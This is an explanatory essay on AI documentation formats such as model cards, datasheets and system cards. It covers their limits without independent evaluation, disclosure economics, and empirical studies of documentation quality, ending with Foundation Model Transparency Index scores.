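# AI documentation as a route to transparency and reproducibility, and its limits without independent evaluation

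## What AI documentation is and what it is expected to do

AI documentation is a structured account of a dataset, a model or an AI system, usually written by its developer. A dataset is a collection of examples used to train or test a model. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product that combines one or more models with other software, filters and rules of use. Researchers began to propose standard formats for this documentation in 2018. Large AI companies now publish it with major releases, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require it. Advocates expect it to inform users, let others reproduce results and make developers accountable for what they build.

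A newspaper that wants software to help moderate its readers' comments might consider the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) includes a one-page description of the classifier. From it, the newspaper can learn that Jigsaw intends the classifier to support human moderators, not to replace them, and that the training data include comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times with labels from crowdworkers. It can also learn that version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", and that version 5 does better. The comparison uses a variant of the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).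 The variant is calculated separately for each group, using comments that mention the group mixed with a background sample of comments about other groups.

The page gives the newspaper only limited information. The training data are proprietary, and the test sentences are artificial, made by inserting identity terms into templates. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. Because the test set is public, a newspaper with a capable engineer could run the sentences through the service itself. Otherwise, it has only the developer's description to rely on.

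### The main kinds of document

Three of the standard formats appeared within about seven months of each other. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) took their idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component, however simple, with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They argued that a biased dataset can spread its effects through a machine-learning system, much as a faulty capacitor can upset a whole circuit. A datasheet for a dataset answers set questions about why and how its creators made it, what it contains and how others should use it. According to the later journal version, the team posted its first draft on 23 March 2018.

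In *FactSheets* (August 2018), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research proposed a document for finished AI services. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that its product meets a standard, often based on its own tests. They chose the service as their unit because a customer of, say, a speech-translation service never deals with the separate models inside it, and because components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

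Model cards followed in October. A model card is a short document, one or two pages in the original proposal, that describes a model's intended uses, training, test results and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down the test results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a bad result for some of the people affected. They compared this to car safety, where testers introduced crash dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

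The term "system card" has had two meanings. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, 2022) proposed a document that shows how the parts of a system interact. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), explained that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend pictures in another, and that a model card describes neither product. Meta's pilot explained to ordinary users how Instagram ranks their feed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges both model cards and system cards as inspiration, but it is a long safety report on a new language model, comparing the model's behaviour before and after OpenAI added safeguards. The term now usually means a long report that a developer publishes with a major model release, covering capability tests, safety tests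 and safeguards.

Risk reports are a more recent kind of document, in which a developer goes beyond describing test results and argues from evidence how large a given risk from its models is. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, whereas it publishes a system card with each model. Each risk report covers every publicly deployed model and some that only Anthropic's staff use. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

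### Three meanings of reproducibility

Advocates of nearly all these formats promise better reproducibility, meaning that others can obtain a reported result again. The word is used for three different achievements, and documentation contributes to each in its own way.

One way to reproduce a result is to rerun the original materials. If Jigsaw released version 5 of its classifier along with the test sentences and scoring code, anyone could run them and should get the published scores. Documentation supports this mostly by recording what was used. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to let auditors establish which version of a service was running on a given date, which data had gone into it and which settings the developer had used at each retraining.

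Another use of documentation is to rebuild a system from its description. A second team would read how Jigsaw gathered and labelled comments, collect its own, train its own classifier and check whether it behaved like the original. The description must be much more detailed for this purpose, because the second team has to guess any choice the author left out. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which sets out what a fully open release should contain, expects data documentation to help by detailing the entire preparation of the data. In the 2020 version of *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues wrote that researchers without access to a dataset could use its datasheet to reconstruct it. The later journal version says only that they may be able to create alternative datasets with similar characteristics.

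The last is to reach the same finding on new data. For example, a reader might test whether version 5 also treats identity terms evenly in real comments at a newspaper whose readers write differently. This is external validation, which tests a model on data from a setting other than the one in which it was developed. A model can fail it even if rerunning the original tests reproduces every published number exactly. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, consider external validation especially important because machine-learning models tend to fail silently, producing normal-looking output even on data quite unlike their training data. A document can help a reader plan such a test but cannot replace it.

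### Who does the testing

Test results in a document may come from the developer's own staff or from people the developer has recruited or hired. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than fifty outside experts, in fields from chemistry to law, to probe early versions for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI chose the fields and the people, decided which versions they saw and wrote up the findings. It acknowledged that its selection had introduced biases, for example towards people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. Readers therefore learn about the experts' work through the company, though none of this makes that work dishonest.

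Independent evaluation is testing or review by people whom the developer does not control and who can reach and publish an unfavourable conclusion. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT when she noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers went on to test commercial products, without a commission from any vendor. They found that three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to about a third of the time on darker-skinned women.

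Anthropic's risk reports fall between self-assessment and independent evaluation, because the company selects the external reviewers itself, with the approval of a trust that forms part of its governance. Its policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Reviewers may publish criticism if it contains no confidential information. The company calls the practice an experiment, and its policy requires a full review only in limited circumstances.

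### The case for documentation

*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit organisation in Washington, reviews 37 proposed documentation formats and 21 empirical studies and identifies four benefits that advocates expect. Later users can learn from the documentation what a system is for and where it fails. Engineers, lawyers and designers can use it as a common basis for discussing risks. Writing it may lead developers to think about ethical consequences, and may also improve a team's general habits, such as justifying its choices. These benefits were largely hypotheses, since only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence.

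Some of those benefits arise inside the company and don't require outside readers. The expected benefits for everyone else depend on a series of steps: the author records the facts, the developer publishes them, a reader understands them and acts on them, and other people can check that they are true. Each step depends on its own assumptions.

Documentation can record the relevant facts only if its author knows them and writes them down in time. Chmielinski and colleagues observe that developers commonly write their documents after building the system, when some of the information may already be lost. The work also takes hours that somebody has to pay for, and Winecoff and Bogen point out that the people who write documentation are often not the ones who benefit from it. *Robust*, the last of the four CLeAR principles, means that someone keeps the document up to date. However, *AI Transparency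 Atlas* (2025) reports that major updates to a model rarely lead to a matching update of its documentation.

Transparency is the availability of information that lets people outside the developer understand and judge a system. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish it from documentation, since a company can keep complete records and release none of them. Developers can have good reasons to withhold information. Chmielinski and colleagues, who think documentation should be mandatory, would still let developers redact personal data, trade secrets and details that invite misuse. Meta worried that a very detailed system card could help attackers reverse-engineer the system. But the same discretion also allows selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes the favourable information and omits the rest without stating anything false.

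Readers also need to be able to understand what the developer has released. The CLeAR principles of *comparable* and *legible* address this, but they conflict. A fixed format lets a buyer compare two models, but it leaves out details that matter for only one of them. For software that looks for cancer in scans, the most important figure is the share of cancers it catches. Overall accuracy may be more useful for a spam filter, because losing a genuine email can be as bad as letting spam through. Different readers also need different information. A data scientist wants performance figures, a compliance officer wants the licence and the origin of the data, and a person whom the system affects may want to know mainly whether it is biased. Chmielinski and colleagues suggest separate versions for separate audiences, which adds to the work of documentation.

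Readers can act on information only if it bears on the decision they face (the *actionable* principle). Winecoff and Bogen describe a music recommender whose developers measured how well it mirrors listeners' existing tastes. The score may be correct but of little use to a team that wants to introduce people to new genres. Readers also need some power to act, such as another product to buy, the authority to add a safeguard, or a regulator or court to turn to.

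Finally, checking depends on access to the same version of the system and to suitable test data. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to include public datasets in their evaluations, and Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be permanent records, so that a supplier could add test results but never remove them. If a developer will not give outsiders access to its system, an attestation might replace some of this checking. An attestation uses cryptography or secure hardware to prove that a stated fact about a computation is true.

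### The case against relying on it

Sceptics can accept all these assumptions except the last and still object that the document is written by an interested party. The developer wants to sell the model or get permission to deploy it, and it also chooses the tests, metrics, conditions and wording. It can mislead without lying, for example by running ten evaluations and reporting only the six that went well. A better template will not solve this, because it sets the headings but does not control what the developer writes under them. The document may even do harm if a buyer sees a thorough-looking card and skips tests they would have run on an undocumented model.

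The people who invented the formats acknowledge their limits. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to serve as proof of what a dataset contains. Chmielinski and colleagues, some of whom contributed to the original papers on datasheets, FactSheets, model cards and system cards, call documentation necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

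Still, many markets rely on what sellers say about their own products. A company selling shares in the United States writes its own prospectus, and the Securities and Exchange Commission examines the draft and expects corrections. American manufacturers may declare many consumer products safe based on their own tests, though the law requires children's products to be tested by a laboratory that the safety regulator accepts. A written claim also gives critics something specific to test and to hold against its author. Arnold and colleagues hoped that competition would encourage suppliers to document their services. They had in mind what economists call a market for lemons, where buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will not pay extra for good ones, so better sellers lose out. A supplier with a good service therefore has a reason to document it. But the argument works only if buyers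 can tell an honest FactSheet from a flattering one.

The early proposals differ on how to tell whether documentation is misleading. Arnold and colleagues worried that suppliers would choose flattering test conditions, so they proposed standardising metrics and conditions precisely enough for customers to reproduce the figures themselves. Third-party certification would then probably be needed, if at all, only for regulated, public-sector and very high-stakes uses. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that model cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended third-party audits and deliberate attempts to make a model fail. A newspaper considering Jigsaw's model for moderating comments would need a standard test and an engineer to run it under the first proposal, and under the second would also need someone outside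 Jigsaw to have looked for failures that no standard test covers.

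## How documents are written, and what writing them does for their authors

A model card has nine sections. Under *model details*, the author gives the developer's name, the date, the version, the type of model, the licence and a contact address. A newspaper that hears of a fault in a toxicity classifier, for example, needs the version number to find out whether its own copy has the fault. Under *intended use*, the author describes the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a warning not to run a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

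*Factors* are the things that could make a model work better or worse, such as who is in a photograph, which camera took it and how good the light was. Under *metrics*, the author explains the choice of performance measures and gives any threshold, such as the toxicity score above which the newspaper's software would hold a comment back for a moderator. *Evaluation data* and *training data* cover the datasets used to test and train the model. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may be unable to describe its training data in full, but they want it to report at least the share of each relevant group. *Quantitative analyses* contains the test results. *Ethical considerations* covers matters such as the use of sensitive data and the risks the developer foresaw, and *caveats and recommendations* covers any remaining concerns. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*,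 criticise the template for leaving ethics as a vague concept at the end of the document. They suspect this is one reason developers write so little about ethics.

A datasheet is more work. Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, used a version with 51 questions in seven groups:

| Group | Questions | Example | Purpose |
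|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Who created the dataset, and on whose behalf? | To make the creators' reasons and funding clear |
| Composition | 16 | Which demographic groups does it identify, and how large is each? | To let users judge whether the data suit their task |
| Collection | 11 | Did the people in the data know about the collection? | To bring out problems of consent, and to help others build a similar dataset |
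| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | What did the creators change or remove? | To warn users whose task needs something now lost, such as word order |
| Uses | 5 | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? | To prevent misuse |
| Distribution | 6 | Which licence applies? | To tell users what they may do with the data |
| Maintenance | 7 | Will anyone correct errors, and how will users hear of it? | To keep users on a current version |

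Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before they collect any data, and then to answer each group of questions at the matching stage of the work. A team that reads the question about consent before collecting data can still ask for consent. Gebru and colleagues also worded the questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers.

These formats work best for a model with one task or a dataset with a clear purpose. A model that generates text or images needs more fields, and *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added items such as how much text the model can take in at once, how fast it responds and which languages and media it handles. The system cards that large developers now publish with their releases also cover safety tests and safeguards. A system card depends on the work of many people, whereas one engineer can fill in a model card.

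### Results broken down by group

Suppose that a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 cases and reports that it is 95% accurate. The test set contains 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Cases | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Group B | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

A person in group B is almost eight times as likely as a person in group A to get a wrong result. Group B makes up a tenth of the cases but accounts for 46% of the errors. Overall accuracy changes little when the classifier gets worse for the smaller group. If accuracy for group B fell from 77% to 67%, overall accuracy would only drop from 95% to 94%. Overall accuracy also doesn't predict how well the classifier would perform in a place with a different population. In a town where half the people belong to group B, the same classifier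 would be right 87% of the time.

The average for group B may hide a further difference. If group B consists of 50 men and 50 women, and the classifier is right for 45 of the men, it is right for only 32 of the women (64%). Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the point with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men.

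Smaller groups also give less certain results. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for group B runs from about 68% to 84%, while the one for group A is only about two points wide. The gap between the groups is too large to be explained by sampling error, but a test set with only 50 women is too small to give a precise result for them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that datasets suitable for this kind of breakdown were not yet common. Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. The researchers recommend using people's own descriptions of themselves or stating clearly that the labels record how others perceived them.

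### Whether writing makes authors notice problems

For dataset creators, Gebru and colleagues mainly intended datasheets to encourage careful reflection. To test this directly, researchers could follow people building their own datasets, have half of them write a datasheet as they work, and compare the problems each half finds. The available studies each test only part of this.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning a project for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs, selected so that 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Boyd also gave eleven randomly chosen engineers a datasheet. Seven of the eleven raised an ethical problem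 while thinking aloud, compared with four of the twelve without a datasheet.

The difference is in the direction advocates would hope for, but with so few people, chance alone would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time. The study also tested the effect of reading a datasheet, not of writing one. Boyd had filled in the datasheet, which stated that the people in the data were mostly male and white, so the engineers could benefit from somebody else's reflection. One engineer read all of it and jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task, but said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reading that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. Asking questions was effective too. In the interviews afterwards, which moved from general questions to one about ethics, all the remaining engineers without a datasheet named at least one problem.

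Heger and colleagues studied people who write documentation. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company, asked them to complete a 51-question datasheet for a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again. Two of the paper's authors had helped to invent datasheets, which makes the discouraging results more credible. Of the 11 completed datasheets they analysed, only one was consistently detailed. Most participants read the first part of a question and ignored the follow-up. Asked whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used, five gave some version of "no". Participants did not connect the questions with fairness, privacy or possible harm until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. One said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." They mainly wanted to learn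 from documentation whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset.

A few participants had a better experience and said the exercise made them think critically, even about other datasets. Heger and colleagues also warn against treating the study as a trial of datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once, in a 15-page Word document, although Gebru and colleagues had recommended adapting the questions and spreading them over the project. Ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that grow continuously, which the format was never intended for. The study is still good evidence of what happens when a busy team receives a long form after most of the work is done.

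Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tried to put the prompts where data scientists work. Their tool, DocML, is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program for keeping code, results and notes together in a "notebook". DocML displays the sections of a model card next to the code, with an explanation and examples for each, and warns the user about empty sections before exporting the card. Users can also link a section to the code it describes.

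In their experiment, 16 people worked on a notebook with an incomplete model card. Eight of them, chosen at random, were assigned to use DocML. All 16 had learned about model cards beforehand. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card. Three people in the DocML group and none in the other wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used data on race and ethnicity. However, a technical fault kept the tool from one of the three until the end of the second task. Without that person, two of seven people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, compared with none of eight in the other. If DocML had no effect, chance alone would put both of those people in its group one time in five.

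If documentation does make authors more alert, the prompt probably matters more than the finished document. Boyd's engineers responded to a question, and Bhat's participants worked with a heading about ethics in front of them. Neither experiment shows that an author who fills in the form will discover a problem nobody has pointed out, and most of Heger's participants did not look for one.

### Why documents drift from their systems

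A card that is accurate at release can be wrong a month later, because developers keep improving their models, usually with new data, and may forget to update the card. Even in an hour-long experiment, six of the eight people who worked without DocML corrected the card but not the notes in the notebook, so the two disagreed. Because DocML keeps the card inside the notebook, six of the eight people who used it avoided this.

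DocML did not help authors find existing errors, though. Bhat and colleagues had planted three contradictions between the card and the notebook, in the descriptions of the data, the software library and the training settings. The group without DocML fixed 10 out of 24, and the group with it fixed 9. A link takes the author to the right code, but the author still has to read it and notice that the card is wrong.

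Some cards are inaccurate from the start because their authors copied the text. In 2022, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, surveyed eight people about model cards. Its *User Studies* reports that respondents found the sections on uses, limitations and risks the hardest to write. The company responded by offering default text on bias, risks and limitations, partly drawn from the cards of popular models of the same type. This makes a first card easier to produce, and Hugging Face reports that more people produced one. But text that suits every model of a type cannot include what a developer has learned about a particular model.

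Developers who adapt an existing model have another reason to copy. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, note that the cards of adapted models often extend the original card. One of their examples is a compressed version of Meta's Llama 2, whose card combines the original text with new material. Compression and further training can change how a model behaves, so a copied statement about limitations may not be true of the adapted model.

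A developer's own sources can contradict each other when one of them isn't updated. Toma and colleagues found that the research paper for the third version of OpenAI's large Whisper model, which transcribes speech, describes an input of 80 frequency channels, while the configuration file sets 128. For BLOOM, a multilingual language model, the paper and the configuration file give vocabulary sizes that differ by 200. An author who relies on the paper will put the wrong figure in the card.

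Data that arrive continuously make the problem worse. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study, asked when the data were collected, said that collection had started when the company was founded and never stopped. Several others regarded the code as the best documentation because they expected any separate text to go out of date. The template offers little help. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared three documentation frameworks and found that only IBM's FactSheets cover how a developer keeps a system accurate over time.

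It is often unclear who is responsible for writing the documentation. The data scientists in Heger's study, who worked with finished datasets, did not know how colleagues had collected the data, and the engineers who handled the raw data did not know how others would label it. One participant wondered whether finding the missing answers was someone else's responsibility. Only one of the 14 asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Hugging Face describes a similar problem with model cards, since product managers may be too far from the model to describe it well, while engineers tend to stress only the information that interests them. Bhat and colleagues found at least four cards that Hugging Face's staff had written on behalf of a model's creators. Staff who write such cards may not hear when the model changes.

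### Cards written by language models

If people don't have the time to write cards or keep them current, a language model could do it. Toma and colleagues built two tools for this. MCTidy rearranges an existing card to fit the standard template. MCGenie writes a new card from the files in a model's online repository, such as its research paper and configuration files. It gives a language model the files and a description of each section. The language model then fills in what it can, cites the file behind its statements, and marks the remaining sections as lacking information.

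Toma and colleagues tested both tools on 48 popular models from Hugging Face that already had long cards in English. To compare MCGenie's cards with the human ones, they used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scores how similar the lists are. Identical texts score 1, and the average here was 0.9. They recognise that a high score does not make a card correct. Two cards that differ only in the amount of training data they report would probably score close to 1.

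They therefore also used a jury of language models to check the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared every section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. The jury found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had between one and three faulty sections out of 34. Most of the errors misreported a source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset, and about a quarter were plausible guesses without support. No person checked the jury's verdicts in detail. The jury also saw only the files that a card cited, since the complete set was sometimes too long, so it could not detect contradictions between the card and other files.

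MCGenie filled some gaps that human authors had left. Information on how the developer had prepared the test data was missing from 36 human-written cards but only 20 generated ones. MCGenie did worse on content that requires judgement. The number of cards without caveats rose from 3 to 12, and the number without recommendations from 3 to 11. MCTidy also struggled with such content. Although it was instructed only to move text, about a tenth of the sections needed correction, and most of the content it invented concerned topics such as intended users and ethical considerations.

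Zhang and colleagues built a much larger test, the MetaGAI benchmark. It contains 2,541 entries, each of which joins a research paper to the matching pages on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The benchmark needs a reference card for each entry, and language models wrote these too. One model searched the sources for passages relevant to each field, three small models wrote drafts, and a larger one merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. Zhang and colleagues then gave the research paper alone to ten language models and measured how much of the reference card each could reproduce:

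completeness = fields filled in both cards ÷ fields filled in the reference card

If the reference card has 20 completed fields and the new card completes 15 of them, the new card's completeness is 0.75, whether or not the content is right. To assess the content, three language models rated a sample of 500 entries from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and faithfulness to the source. The best performer, Qwen3-30B, averaged 4.55 for model cards but left out 21% of the fields. On average, the ten models completed more than 70% of fields such as model details and performance figures, but fewer than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance, about which the sources contain little information.

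These scores depend on the quality of the reference cards. Two human experts rated a sample of 100 and agreed that the merged versions were better than the raw drafts, but their average ratings for the same set of cards were 4.5 and 3.7. Qwen3-30B may have had an advantage because it did the searching when Zhang and colleagues built the reference cards. That cannot fully explain its performance, because GPT-OSS-20B merged drafts for the reference cards and still came close to last. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

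Gebru and colleagues oppose any automation of datasheets, because creators who don't write the answers lose the occasion to reflect and to change what they are doing. Heger's participants wanted as much automation as possible. The evidence favours splitting the work. Software is well suited to copying version numbers, training settings and dataset sizes from the files that define them, and to updating them whenever those files change. But a person still has to notice and record that the labellers rushed the last batch, or that the people in a set of photographs never agreed to this use. Automation can remove only the reflection that was already happening, so little would be lost for the participants who answered Heger's questions in a line or less.

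## What developers disclose when they are free to choose

Until recently, almost all AI documentation was voluntary, so developers could choose what to leave out. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an economic argument that suggests this freedom should matter less than it seems. A seller whose product is better than buyers expect has a reason to prove it. Once the best sellers have done so, buyers think less of the rest, which gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

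Suppose three developers sell rival systems of quality 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know that the market contains one of each, but not which is which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes anything, every system sells for the average, 60. The developer of the 90 system can publish its test results and charge 90. Buyers then know that the two undocumented systems are the 60 and the 30, so they pay 45 for either. Now the developer of the 60 system gains 15 by publishing. That leaves only the 30 system, and buyers will pay 30 for it whether or not its developer publishes.

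*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains that this argument assumes buyers can verify what sellers disclose, disclosure costs little, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If AI markets met these conditions, readers could treat an empty section in a model card as a sign that the developer had something unfavorable to report.

### Where the argument can fail

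If buyers cannot check claims, all three developers can say their system is worth 90. Buyers then believe none of them, and every system sells for 60 again. This is the market for lemons that Arnold and colleagues had in mind.

Anyone can check the parameter count of an open-weight model, meaning one whose learned parameters are public, but outsiders usually cannot confirm which data a developer used for training. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which applies the economics of disclosure to AI markets, points out that voluntary model cards and benchmark results also leave room for selective disclosure. In principle, buyers should assume the worst about every missing test, but they may not know which tests the developer could have run. A developer can also avoid awkward questions by not running a test at all. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers choose not to learn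 about their own quality because buyers would then expect them to disclose it.

Now suppose buyers can check everything, but publishing costs a developer 20. The developer of the system worth 90 still publishes, because it keeps 70 after costs and would get only 60 by staying silent. The developer of the system worth 60 would keep 40 by publishing but can get 45 by staying silent. Unravelling therefore stops after one step, and buyers overpay by 15 for the system worth 30.

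In another possible outcome, buyers assume that any undocumented system is a 30, and the developer of the 60 system publishes because the 40 left after the cost of publishing is better than 30. But the two weaker developers could then announce that they are staying silent because of the cost, and that buyers should expect a quality of 45. Buyers would have reason to believe them, because both would gain from the announcement, while the developer of the 90 system would still do better by publishing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) applies a test of this kind to a more general model, and full disclosure fails it whenever partial disclosure is also a possible outcome.

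The cost of disclosure can also differ between developers. If the system worth 90 depends on a trade secret, and publishing would reveal it at a cost of 50, its developer would be left with 40 and would prefer to stay silent. Buyers then cannot distinguish the best system from the worst, which benefits the developer of the system worth 30.

Firms may choose not to disclose information even when disclosure costs nothing. The economists Hotz and Xiao studied firms whose products differ in several respects and whose customers want different things. In some of these markets, better-informed customers respond more strongly to price. Firms then compete harder on price and earn less, so even a firm with a good product may prefer to withhold information. Jin and colleagues also mention a model in which a seller withholds good news because publishing it now would make silence harder to explain later.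 A developer that expects an annual scorecard could reason the same way.

The remaining assumption is that buyers distrust undocumented systems. If they instead assume that such a system is average and pay 60 for it, only the developer of the system worth 90 gains by publishing. Jin and colleagues tested this assumption in the laboratory. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it, but could not lie about it. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer to the truth. In theory, a player who is not shown the number should guess 1, so anyone with a higher number should reveal it.

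Players with the highest numbers revealed them almost every time, but some with middling numbers kept them hidden and benefited, because the guessers guessed too high. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number right after each round, but much more slowly when they received only overall statistics. Buyers of AI systems rarely get such direct feedback. If a company's new chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the company is unlikely to hear that the developer saw the same fault in a test it never published.

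Unravelling is often incomplete in other markets too. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed evidence mainly from health care, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often fails to occur, which creates a need for disclosure by third parties. Jin and colleagues note that many restaurants did not display their hygiene grades until they had to, and that many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

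### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of voluntary AI documentation. It examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 had a model card. The paper reports this share as 44.2%, but its counts give 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of the missing cards belonged to models that few people used. The study then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

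| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Some sections did not contain the information their headings indicated. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, and so about 4% of all cards, discussed results, which tended to be averages over a whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely to get developers to examine the differences in performance that such averages can hide. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appear to be text that model-building software inserted automatically.

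The effort of running an evaluation explains this gap at least as well as a wish to hide bad news does, since authors already have their training settings to hand. Many people who upload models also have nothing to sell and little reason to care what readers infer from a missing section. The fuller cards of popular models fit the unravelling argument better, since their authors have a larger audience to impress. But the high share of citations suggests that many of these models came from research groups, which are used to writing up their work. A good card may also make a model more popular, a possibility that Liang and colleagues tested by adding cards to 42 models.

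*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. The researchers searched the cards for terms from a list of risks published by the US standards institute NIST. Information security came up for 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for 256, and harmful bias for 183.

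A keyword search overstates how much developers disclose, because it counts a card that mentions bias only to say that nobody has tested for it. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions under which the safeguards fail. Only 21.2% of the models came with an acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may not do with a model. This figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, because their cards and licences do not refer to Alibaba's published usage policy.

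Within this sample, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a model's card contained, which suggests that user demand does not drive disclosure. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using many of these terms and Qwen few. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards among the 100 most popular models, but they compared these with tens of thousands of others, many of them obscure. Popularity may distinguish serious releases from abandoned experiments without predicting which serious releases are better documented.

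The two studies cannot show whether documentation improved between 2022 and 2026. Liang and colleagues counted everything on the site, including the work of hobbyists, while Chae and colleagues counted only the most popular models of one type. They also looked for different things, one for a section on limitations and the other for a field about safety.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

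The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the most systematic record of what large developers disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which many products can be built. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and is still the latest as of December 2026.

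Each company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing the amount of computing power used in the final training run, and another for disclosing the five largest sources of licensed data. A company that lacks a piece of information can still earn the point by naming whoever holds it.

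The researchers asked companies to write reports covering all 100 indicators. Seven did so, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest its scores. A company earns a point for disclosing something specific enough to meet the criterion, whether or not the information is true or the practice is good. For example, a company could earn a point by disclosing that it trained on pirated books.

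| Company | Score in 2025 | Who wrote the report | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Company | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers | No |
| Google | 41 | Company | No |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers | Yes |
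| Mistral | 18 | Researchers | No |
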